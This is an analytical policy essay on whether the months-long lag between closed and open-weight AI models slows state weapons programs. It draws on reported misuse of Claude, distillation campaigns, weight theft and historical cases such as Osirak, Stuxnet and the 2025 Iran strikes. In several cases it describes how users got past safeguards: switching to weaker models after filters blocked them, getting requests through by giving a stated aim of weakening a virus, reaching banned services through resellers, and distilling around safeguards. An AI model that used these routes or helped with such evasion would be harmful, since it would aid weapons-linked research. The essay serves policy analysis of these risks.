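A state that needs a weapon before a war starts may lose the whole benefit of it by finishing two months late. A new government may cancel a program that was almost complete. In these cases, the assumption that conditions will be no worse later is false, and a delay of a few months can become permanent.

How often a delay would allow another event to end the program depends on the length of the delay and how common such events are. Suppose a war, a coup or an inspection has a 10% chance each year of ending the program. A program that would otherwise have finished then faces an additional risk of about 1.7% if it is two months late, and about 5% if it is six months late. A government that greatly fears the weapon may place a high value on even these small chances of stopping it altogether, though it cannot count on them.

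Hymans thinks China's nuclear project narrowly escaped the Cultural Revolution. The project would have had to run more than a year late to be caught up in it, so a four-month delay would have made no difference.

A government that sees a deadline coming can also change its plans. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes three strategies. A state can hedge, building up civilian technology while postponing the decision to make a weapon. It can hide a weapons program, or sprint openly towards a weapon. States switch between these strategies, and one that is hiding may sprint if it fears exposure. Sprinting can make up for lost time, but it does not always work. In 1990, Iraq tried to make a bomb within months and failed.

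Allison and Herzog also give a reason a short delay might have a larger effect. In their model, a state's ability to evade detection grows smoothly as AI improves, while others' ability to detect it improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. A delayed program might therefore still be at a vulnerable stage when detection next jumps, and the state might have to pause or retreat. Between jumps, however, hiding gets easier with time, so the same delay could help the state. They say their model is meant to structure the analysis rather than predict events, and it cannot establish which effect is more likely.

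The lag is therefore worth more against a state with a deadline than against one that can wait. But nobody can time the delay to fall just before the deadline, and such a state has more reason to look for a model elsewhere.

### If AI progress becomes very fast

A four-month lag may soon mean a large difference between what open and closed models can do. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the length of tasks that AI agents can complete has recently been doubling about every four months. At that rate, open models that are four months behind closed ones can complete tasks only about half as long.

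The difference could become much larger. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only three. When the leader reached the end, a state four months behind would still have the model from month 14, less than halfway up the scale. Lacking an AI better than any human scientist would be a more serious disadvantage than having a slightly worse assistant. Allison and Herzog think that, in the worst case, frontier models could rival entire weapon design teams within a few years.

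The delay still can't exceed the four-month lag, because the state gets the better model four months later and can then do everything it would have done with it earlier. But k becomes very large, so the state loses nearly the whole lag instead of half of it. The delay may also become long compared with the work. With the most extreme speed-ups that Hebenstreit and colleagues consider, their 36-month project takes 3.6 months, which is less than the lag.

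The time that AI does not shorten limits this effect. Biological processes take up three of those 3.6 months. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior researchers about the extreme figures, and nearly all thought they were too high for designing and carrying out experiments. In the ten-year example, 96 months of work remain even if AI reduces the other 24 to nothing, and four months is only about 4% of that. This conclusion would change if AI also made building plants and running tests much faster.

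Progress may also be slower than in Gan's scenario. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that shortages of human labour, computing power or data could limit how much AI speeds up its own development.

If progress is that fast, the assumption that conditions stay unchanged becomes the weak point. A rival with a four-month head start might use it to build defences, find the hidden program or gain a decisive military advantage, so a weapon that arrived only four months late might already be useless. The bound doesn't account for this. Even a short lag would then be valuable, mainly because of what the leading state did with its own models in the meantime.

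### Counting only the extra delay

The analysis so far assumes that the state can only wait for open weights. Commey considers a state that also looks for a substitute, meaning any other model or source that gives it the capability it wants. In his model, the state finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate of λ per year, so the chance that it still lacks one after t years is exp(−λt), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If the state has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add.

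If a developer withholds a model with a usefulness of q to the state, the question is how much more capability the state would have had after t years if the developer had published it. A state that has found a substitute by then would have gained nothing. The expected gain from publication is therefore

q · exp(−λt).

Commey illustrates the model with a rate of 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries, or an average wait of about 1.05 years for a substitute. At this rate, the chance that the state still lacks a substitute is about 39% after one year and under 0.01% after ten. By the planned end of a ten-year program, the state would almost certainly have an equivalent model even if the developer had not published the original.

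The rate is an illustrative assumption. Commey says nobody has measured how long sophisticated actors need to find a substitute. In another example he uses a rate of 0.2 per year, at which the average wait is five years and the chance of still having no substitute is 82% after one year and 14% after ten. Keeping the rate constant is also a simplification. One foreign release could give every state a substitute on the same day, and a state that has worked on its own model for three years is presumably closer to having one than a state that has just started.

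His formula also describes what the state has on one date, not how far its program has progressed. Two states may have equally good models in the tenth year, but the one that got its model earlier has had longer to use it. To give the program's delay, the delay formula must use the lag or the wait for a substitute, whichever is shorter.

Suppose a state finds a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year by some route other than published weights, and uses whichever comes first, the substitute or an open model. The averages below are for the 24 months of work in the earlier example, with k still at 2.

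| Open model arrives after | Average wait for a model | Average delay to the program |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months |
| 12 months | 7.7 months | 3.9 months |
| Never | 12.6 months | 5.4 months |

(The delay in the last row is less than half the wait because the state sometimes finishes the work before it finds a substitute.)

A restriction that lengthened the lag from four months to twelve would delay this program by an extra 2.2 months on average. If the state had no chance of finding a substitute, the same restriction would add four months. At Commey's slower rate of 0.2, it would add about 3.5 months. The added delay therefore varies by state, and in each of these cases it is shorter than the eight months added to the lag.

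Whether the extra delay justifies a restriction depends on the restriction's other costs and benefits. Commey compares controlled access with open release in a simple version of his model, in which harm rises in proportion to the adversary's capability. The faster the adversary finds substitutes, the less harm control prevents, while its other costs and benefits stay the same. There may therefore be a rate of substitution below which control is better for society and above which open release is better. But control may be better at every rate if open release would let many less capable people cause serious harm, and open release may be better at every rate if the benefits of openness are large enough.

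Defenders also have to wait when a model is restricted. Commey's illustrative rate for defenders finding a substitute is 0.7 per year, an average wait of about 1.4 years, which is longer than the adversary's. If defenders instead find substitutes at 1.5 per year and the adversary at 0.2, the adversary waits longer. Publishing the model then adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversary's expected capability after one year as to the defenders', assuming the model is equally useful to both.

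A state that already has an adequate substitute loses no time, however long the developer withholds the model. Commey shows that restricting the model may still be worthwhile, but only if this prevents enough misuse by others and lasting harm to outweigh what defenders and ordinary users lose.

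## Other ways a state can get a frontier model

A state that wants a strong AI model can download published weights, but it can also get accounts on a closed service, train its own model on a closed model's answers, steal a closed model's weights, or get a model from its own AI companies. If any of these works quickly, the lag between closed and open models is a poor measure of how long the state has to wait.

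### Accounts on closed services

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but people there use it anyway, often through resellers. Most of the public evidence about this use comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September. It describes operations that Anthropic shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, involving cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological research, conventional weapons, and distillation by other AI developers. The users worked with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, of distillation, involved a model from the more capable Fable or Mythos class. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they don't show how common such use is.

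Five of the cases concern biology, and Anthropic does not name the countries or institutions involved. The case with the clearest military link began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus and study changes that affect how it spreads and escapes immunity. They appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs, so Anthropic infers that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

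Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from the weakest class on offer. Anthropic thinks these models provided mainly clerical help. The project was at an early stage, but the data suggested the research group had samples of the virus.

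A reseller's customer got much more capable help from Opus 5, which drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for a state-associated laboratory that planned to work with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's filters let the request through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

The other two biology cases involved toxins and venoms, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher in a state-supported program built a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them. The stated goal was to develop new medicines, including painkillers, but the catalogue also included molecules that paralyse. A second researcher redesigned toxins for a national research program and told Claude to keep parts of the quarterly progress reports vague.

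None of this shows that anyone was making a weapon. Anthropic describes the people as working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant to be weaponised, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). A military institute might also study a virus to protect soldiers from it. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

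Scientists in a weapons program may not know what their work is for. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons network, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Even a complete record of a scientist's conversations with Claude might therefore not reveal the program's purpose.

The six conventional-weapons cases leave less doubt about purpose, though several leave doubt about who was behind the work and whether it succeeded.

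| Country | What the users worked on | What Anthropic could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket, and two missile projects | They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. No evidence of a working weapon in service |
| China | Specification and proposal for a system to intercept torpedoes | Probable link to a defence manufacturer, but no firm attribution |
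| China | Software for jamming and suppressing air defences, with a scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan | Links to Chinese research institutes, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences |
| China | Briefings on foreign directed-energy weapons and their suppliers | Sources were public. Intended readers were senior officials |
| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Tests in simulation and on real circuit boards. Probably freelancers, whose claims of state funding Anthropic could not verify |
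| Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses | Some customers were in government or defence. Others remain unconfirmed |

None of these projects was for a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, but two of them involved delivery and purchasing, which also hold up such programs. One of the Yemeni projects was a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and delivery was the weak point of Iraq's biological program. In the Russian purchasing case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, compare prices and draft tender documents. Anthropic says this automated work that would have taken a clerk a great deal of time. A program waiting for equipment rather than scientific advice could still gain from a model that does its paperwork, although Anthropic does not report whether the goods arrived.

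### Distillation

A state can also benefit when its companies train their models on a closed model's answers. This requires engineers and computing power on a scale that only a serious AI developer has, so it is an option for a national AI industry rather than a weapons laboratory.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, SenseTime, Xiaomi and Z.ai. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, with more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. Moonshot's had over 23 million in the same months. Two days before Anthropic published these figures, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused five of the same companies and StepFun of distillation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns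 Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and says that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies also say that distillation makes development significantly faster, but do not estimate by how much.

China's government rejects these accusations. Its embassy in Washington called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

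Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell how much of a model's ability comes from distillation. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, notes that some experts doubted Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models launched so close together, Fable 5 in June and K3 on 16 July.

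The agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5. According to Anthropic, nearly all the requests Moonshot relayed over one ten-day period went to Opus. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This is good evidence that K3's training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from that text.

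Distillation can start soon after a closed model goes on sale. By mid-2026, Z.ai had collected billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). GPT-5.5 had come out only in April. If a company that distils a closed model publishes the weights of the resulting model, any other state, including North Korea, can use it without distilling anything itself.

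Distillation may copy a model's dangerous abilities, and it does not copy the model's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can help a model reach dangerous capabilities in biology even if the copied conversations contain little biology, because general reasoning improves performance on almost every task.

However, a developer can make some abilities harder to copy. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distil cyber skills from Anthropic's own model, Fable, but gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Z.ai then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards its staff thought were weaker. If this account is accurate, safeguards on closed models can lengthen the lag in particular subjects, provided that other closed developers' safeguards are equally strong.

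### Theft of the weights

A state that steals a model's weights can run the model privately, as it could an open-weight model, without waiting for anyone to publish an equivalent. RAND (2024) proposed five levels of security for AI companies, each designed to stop more capable attackers than the last. It estimated that an amateur exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model would have less than a 20% chance of success, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. RAND identified 38 types of attack, so its estimates for this one do not give the overall chance of theft.

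In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, though Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at level 3 and that a country like China could overcome such defences. It adds that Anthropic conceded in August that its security was insufficient against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had done better.

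Nobody outside the intelligence services can say whether a state has already stolen a frontier model, partly because a careful thief would have every reason to hide the theft. TIME's *Exclusive Report* said in April 2025 that consultants at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, had learned of one theft of intellectual property from a leading company's AI data centre. The consultants did not say that the thieves took model weights.

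Stealing a model may save a state less time than it seems, because the state gets only one model, as it was when stolen. If an open-weight model matches it four months later, the theft has saved four months, and a state that wants to stay at the frontier has to steal again. Theft saves more time if the developer keeps its best model to itself or restricts it to selected partners, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, and no open equivalent appears for a long time.

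A state could instead steal the knowledge of how to train such models. RAND considers this knowledge harder to protect than weights because it is spread across an organisation. It could stay useful longer than any single model, but only to a state with the chips and engineers to use it.

### China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

China can use all of these routes and doesn't depend entirely on any one. The Insider reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests at its launch. Moonshot planned to publish the weights eleven days later, and the Chinese government could probably have had them sooner. China's industry still relies partly on foreign supplies. The Straits Times reports Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. If he is right about the chips and the American agencies are right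 about distillation, Amodei's proposed controls on both would also delay China's weapons scientists.

Russia has its own developers, such as Sber and Yandex, but the leading models are American and Chinese. Russians have used both. Besides the two weapons cases, Anthropic found a group using Claude for espionage against Ukraine and other European countries, and linked it to a group that others have tied to the Russian state. Anthropic also received requests from a technician handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry. The technician had chosen DeepSeek and probably did not know that DeepSeek was forwarding the requests to Claude. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that distillation may be helping Russia too, but names no Russian company that does it.

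Iranian users have also reached Claude. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that were building surveillance tools and that it associates with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Another user with links to Iran compiled public information to recommend American naval forces as targets. These cases suggest that the restriction on Iranian accounts would not stop a state agency from trying to use a closed model. They do not show that Iran's weapons scientists use one, and none of the six weapons-development cases was Iranian.

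The evidence on North Korea is thinnest. In an August 2025 report, Anthropic described North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit that year. North Koreans can therefore get accounts, and their hackers are among the most successful thieves in the world. But breaking into a cryptocurrency exchange does not prove that they could steal a model's weights. Unless they can steal weights, open models probably matter more to North Korea than to the other three countries.

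### Does the lag bind them?

Anthropic's cases can be read as showing that states already reach closed models, so the lag hardly matters. The orthopoxvirus application is the strongest support for this reading. Opus 5 was on sale by late July 2026, and Anthropic's report covers operations up to August, so the customer had a closed model within about five weeks of its release. If the model doubles the speed of a program's work, a five-week wait delays the program by two and a half weeks, while a four-month lag would delay it by two months. In Commey's terms, the rate of substitution would be very high. Bans did not end access for long either, since the chikungunya platform was back within days.

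But this access was incomplete. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos outside the distillation case, and its filters left the bird flu researcher with only old, weak models. A weapons scientist may be able to use the newest closed model to write software or grant applications, but not for the biology that the developer is trying to block. For that work, the scientist would still have to wait for an open-weight model.

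The opposite reading is that the gap must matter. These users paid for closed models, broke the developer's rules and let a foreign company see their work, which would be odd if a free open-weight model served them equally well.

The bird flu case counts against this argument. Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025. By the time Anthropic found the researcher in May 2026, the best open-weight models had passed GPT-5, a newer and stronger model than Sonnet 4, on Epoch AI's index. The researcher could probably have used a better model for free. Habit, convenience or a lack of suitable hardware may explain the choice of Sonnet 4 better than its capability does. A good interface also matters a lot in programming, which was most of the work in several of the weapons cases.

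The Chinese air-defence case is more informative because the user also ran a self-hosted model on an internal network while building the software with Claude, and connected the software to that model. Anthropic does not identify the model or explain the arrangement. A plausible explanation is that the user wanted the best available help writing the software, but needed the finished product to work on a network that an American company could not monitor or shut off.

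A consultant working for Mali's intelligence service similarly divided the work, using Claude to engineer a national surveillance platform that ran on local models. Banning the account therefore did not shut the platform down. In both cases, a closed model was apparently worth the risk for development, and a self-hosted one was good enough for use.

A secret biological weapons program could not divide its work so easily. It most wants a strong model for the difficult questions, but asking them would reveal the program. It might send its programming and paperwork to a closed model and use an open model on its own machines for the biology. The lag would then delay only the sensitive research.

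Anthropic's data covers only its own platform and the users it identified. It leaves out programs that forbid foreign services altogether, and anything known users did offline. The cases therefore cannot show what share of state weapons scientists use closed models, or whether those who do are representative. If the most dangerous programs are also the most careful, open models' lag behind closed ones may hold them back more than these cases suggest.

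Outsiders also have to take much of the account on trust. Combs quotes this complaint from social media in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*. The American agencies support Anthropic's general claims about distillation, but Anthropic withheld the names needed to check the biology cases. Anthropic also sells a closed model, so it benefits if readers conclude that closed access is safer. It concludes that developers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users, and Andrew Weber said something similar in response to the cases.

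### What the developer gets to see

Anthropic thinks AI companies now have insight into this kind of research that governments and international organisations lack. During the Cold War, a Western government might have highly valued a record of the questions that staff at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, were asking. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities and other AI developers.

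The information developers get from monitoring users is worth more than the bans, at least against a determined state. A ban delays the user but does not take back what the model has already provided. The Yemeni users had built a set of simulation tools that works without Claude. A ban also stops the developer from seeing what the user does next, and the user may open a new account under another name or move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. An intelligence service might sometimes prefer to leave a suspect account open and watch it, but a company that did so would be knowingly helping a possible weapons program.

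How much a developer can see of a state's weapons program depends on the capability gap between the best closed models and open-weight ones. As the gap narrows, a careful program has less reason to risk exposure by using a closed model. A four-month lag may therefore be useful even against a state that can get around it, if the gap is large enough that some of its scientists still use a service where the developer can notice them.

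## What months of delay have bought and could buy

Several governments have used bombs, sabotage or trade controls to delay a rival's nuclear program. The delays that have been estimated usually run from a few months to a few years, a range that overlaps with the lag between closed and open-weight models.

### Osirak and Stuxnet

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The consequences were small for an act of war. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it.

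Historians still argue about whether the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor gained any time. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and France would probably have cut off the fuel if it had caught Iraq trying. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but it also triggered a secret weapons program, which it was supposed to prevent. So if she is right, nobody can express the delay in months.

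Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. Hymans, who notes that Iraq had made no highly enriched uranium by 1991, rates its progress lower. Either way, no other government had used the decade to persuade Iraq to stop or to get inspectors into the secret sites. The program ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the Gulf War and had to let UN inspectors dismantle what remained, a sequence nobody could have planned on in 1981. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns more generally that a strike may halt a program for a while but can also drive it underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

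The United States and Israel covertly sabotaged Iran's nuclear program with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at the Natanz plant around 2010. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), the journalist David Sanger gives the official American estimate of the delay as 18 months to two years, which some outside experts doubted. In a later article on the Belfer Center's website, he puts it at "only a year or so", although the sabotage had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Barzashka considers the evidence of damage circumstantial and thinks the 2009 version of the worm may even have helped Iran on balance.

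Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 to 8,271 kilograms between 2008 and 2013, according to the Cato Institute. The program clearly recovered from the sabotage, though the stock might have grown even faster without it. Iran also seemed to be in no hurry to build a bomb, and a year's delay is worth less against a government that isn't racing. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* cites an American estimate that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in about a year, and a wide consensus that it was unlikely to try in 2011 or 2012.

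Stuxnet's main drawback was exposure. The worm escaped from Natanz onto other computers, where anyone could study it, and Iran learned how deeply foreign agents had penetrated its program. In the following years, the United States and its partners tightened sanctions and negotiated with Iran. They reached an interim deal in November 2013 and, 20 months later, an agreement that capped enrichment at 3.67% and required Iran to give up most of its enriched uranium. Sanger thought it might take years to learn how much the sabotage had contributed.

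The 2015 nuclear agreement held Iran's program back for longer than the Stuxnet worm had, but it depended on both sides keeping to it, and the United States left in 2018. By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade.

### The strikes of June 2025

That month, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Israel killed more than a dozen leading Iranian nuclear scientists. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collected the first official estimates of the setback. The last row of the table gives the later view of American intelligence agencies, as reported in *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

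| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, first report | Setback to the program | "Maybe a few months" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Time until Iran could enrich uranium again | A "matter of months" |
| Pentagon, 2 July 2025 | Setback to the program | One to two years |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | Time to rebuild the three main sites | "Years" |
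| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Setback to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons | "Many years" |
| US intelligence agencies, May 2026 | Time Iran would need to build a bomb | 9 to 12 months, up from 3 to 6 before the strikes |

Some of these figures are compatible, because they measure different things. Iran might need years to rebuild its plants but less than a year to make a bomb, since it probably still has its uranium enriched to 60%, which would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that outside experts James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis think Iran could still build a weapon in a year, using surviving centrifuges, new ones and an undeclared plant. The head of the CIA reportedly sides with the Israeli estimate. But if the American agencies are right, the strikes gained about six months, because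 they destroyed the plants but left Iran with the uranium it had spent years enriching.

The American estimate had not changed by May 2026, although the United States and Israel had begun a second war against Iran on 28 February. That war concentrated on conventional military targets. The estimate gives the time Iran would need if it set out to build a bomb, so the year that had passed since the strikes did not by itself bring Iran within reach of one. American agencies believe that Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003.

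Iran responded to the 2025 strikes by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. It also passed a law halting cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily. In November 2026 they still could not enter any of the bombed sites and did not know the location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the year before, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Foreign governments therefore know less about what Iran is doing with whatever time the strikes gained. The second war did far more harm. Iran severely restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which blocked about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. That war had other aims too, so only part of the harm can be attributed to the effort to delay a bomb.

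Nobody has yet turned this delay into something more durable. No talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work had started by mid-November 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported in July that American analysts did not expect further strikes to soften that position. Ephraim Asculai, who spent four decades at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, allows for a longer delay than the American agencies do. He says in Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan* that the damage may delay Iran by no more than another two or three years, and that a lasting solution would need inspections and an Iranian decision to give up the weapon.

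### Export controls

Export controls are more like a lag than air strikes are, because they withhold a tool instead of destroying one. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries agreed on lists of equipment and materials that they would sell only under conditions. No reliable estimate exists of how long these controls have delayed nuclear programs overall. Their drawbacks have been much smaller than those of a war. Exporters lose some sales and do more paperwork, and poorer countries resent what they see as a way to keep civilian technology from them.

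R. Scott Kemp, a physicist at MIT, doubts that the controls can hold back a determined state. In 2014 he reviewed the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and found that most projects had succeeded without foreign help, often with few people and modest equipment. A basic centrifuge is 1960s technology, and many of the parts and tools for making one are too ordinary to control. Kemp concluded that governments should focus more on why states want the bomb.

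Iraq and Libya are counterexamples. Both relied heavily on foreign suppliers, and neither enriched enough uranium for a weapon. The controls may therefore slow badly run programs, like those Hymans describes, but do little against competent ones.

Even weak programs found ways around export controls. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so a single source outside the controls served three countries, as a single published model could. Libya still had no working enrichment plant in 2003, when American and British officials intercepted a shipload of parts on its way there. The delay lasted because Libya's government gave up the program two months later in return for better relations with the West. Pakistan, which had itself bought centrifuge equipment in Europe, continued its program and built a bomb.

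### How far the comparison goes

A government's decision to fight a war that delays a weapons program by six months is a poor guide to how much it would value four months of delay without a war. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said the 2025 strikes were to "eliminate" Iran's program, so he was hoping for much more than six months.

Iran was also unusually close to a bomb. A six-month delay doubles or triples the time left for a state that needs only three to six months, but adds only about 6% for a program with eight years to go.

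A strike destroys things that a state already has, and the attacker can aim at whatever the rest of the program depends on. Iran has to replace buildings, centrifuges and people to get back to where it was. The damage lasts until the state repairs it, which may be never. A lag in open models leaves the state with its plants, staff and materials. The program keeps working in the meantime, and the lag ends without any effort by the state when somebody publishes the tool.

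The two kinds of delay may interact. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, told Reuters that bombing cannot destroy knowledge but that know-how "certainly can be destroyed", referring to Israel's killing of Iranian scientists. A good open-weight model might help less experienced successors recover some of it. If so, open models' lag would matter more to a program that had just lost its experts than to one that still had them.

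The lag has fewer harmful side effects. It kills nobody and doesn't single out a country, so it is unlikely to provoke a weapons program as the Osirak raid apparently did. It also doesn't drive out inspectors, and it may keep some of a state's scientists on closed models that developers can monitor.

### How much time defenders have

Toner recommends that defenders use the lag to prepare. Against a state program, they usually have longer than the lag, because the state still has to build a weapon after it downloads the model. Suppose a closed model appears today, an open-weight equivalent follows in four months, and the state needs another three years to build a weapon with the model's help. Defenders then have 40 months to prepare, instead of the 36 they would have had without the lag.

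The lag therefore adds at most four months to the already long time a new program needs. The delay is proportionally larger for Russia or North Korea, which may be able to produce a new variant in existing plants.

A government can start many defences today, such as buying masks or building a vaccine factory, whatever the state of AI. The lag between closed and open models matters most for work that needs the closed model itself, such as designing candidate medicines or finding flaws in software, and for people who will not prepare until they have seen what the model can do.

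### The odds of deploying first

A developer can give a model to selected defenders before releasing it to everyone, which Commey calls a defender-first window. He counts the window as a success if the defenders deploy their protection before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at an average rate of μ per year, the adversary finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

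μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat the adversary if they had unlimited time. The expression in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

The lag between closed and open-weight models works like such a window when defenders can use the closed model and the adversary cannot. The table applies the formula to lags of four and twelve months, using Commey's illustrative λ of 0.95 for a sophisticated adversary. His baseline for defenders is μ = 2.5, meaning deployment takes about five months on average. He tests values of μ from 1 to 4, so the five-year row is outside his range.

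| Average time to deploy | 4-month lag | 12-month lag | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (μ = 4) | 65% | 80% | 81% |
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 50% | 70% | 72% |
| 1 year (μ = 1) | 25% | 44% | 51% |
| 5 years (μ = 0.2) | 6% | 12% | 17% |

Lengthening the lag from four months to twelve adds about 20 percentage points for defences that take five months or a year. It adds much less for a defence that takes five years, because the adversary will probably have found a substitute long before then. In Commey's baseline, the best window is 1.72 years, far longer than the current lag, but he warns against treating that as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

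The 6% is probably too high, because Commey's formula assumes that unfinished work is as likely to be finished in the first month as in any later one. Vaccine trials and construction don't work like that, and the chance of finishing a typical five-year project in four months is close to zero.

The formula also understates defenders' chances against weapons, because it treats them as having failed once the adversary has the model, even if the weapon is years away. A stockpile ready a year after the open release would still be in time for a weapon that takes three years to build. The formula suits cyberattacks better, since a hacker can use a new model almost at once.

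### Which defences are fast enough

Past emergencies give a better idea of how long particular defences take.

| Task | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a known virus in sewage | Mpox in California in 2022, from the first US case | 1 month |
| Test an existing drug on a new disease | Dexamethasone for Covid-19 in 2020, from first patient to result | 3 months |
| Adapt an established vaccine | Pandemic flu in 2009, from the first US cases to the first doses | Under 6 months |
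| Develop a new vaccine | Covid-19, from the published genetic sequence to the first British authorisation | 326 days |
| Introduce a rule on screening DNA orders | US rule, from the president's order of 2023 to its planned start | 18 months |
| Develop a new antiviral drug | Paxlovid, from the Covid-19 sequence to US authorisation | 23 months |
| Identify an attacker | US anthrax letters of 2001, until the FBI named its suspect | Nearly 7 years |

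The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. A hundred days would fit inside a four-month lag, but the Covid-19 vaccine took more than 300 days, even with extraordinary funding. It then took nearly another year for half the world's population to get a first dose.

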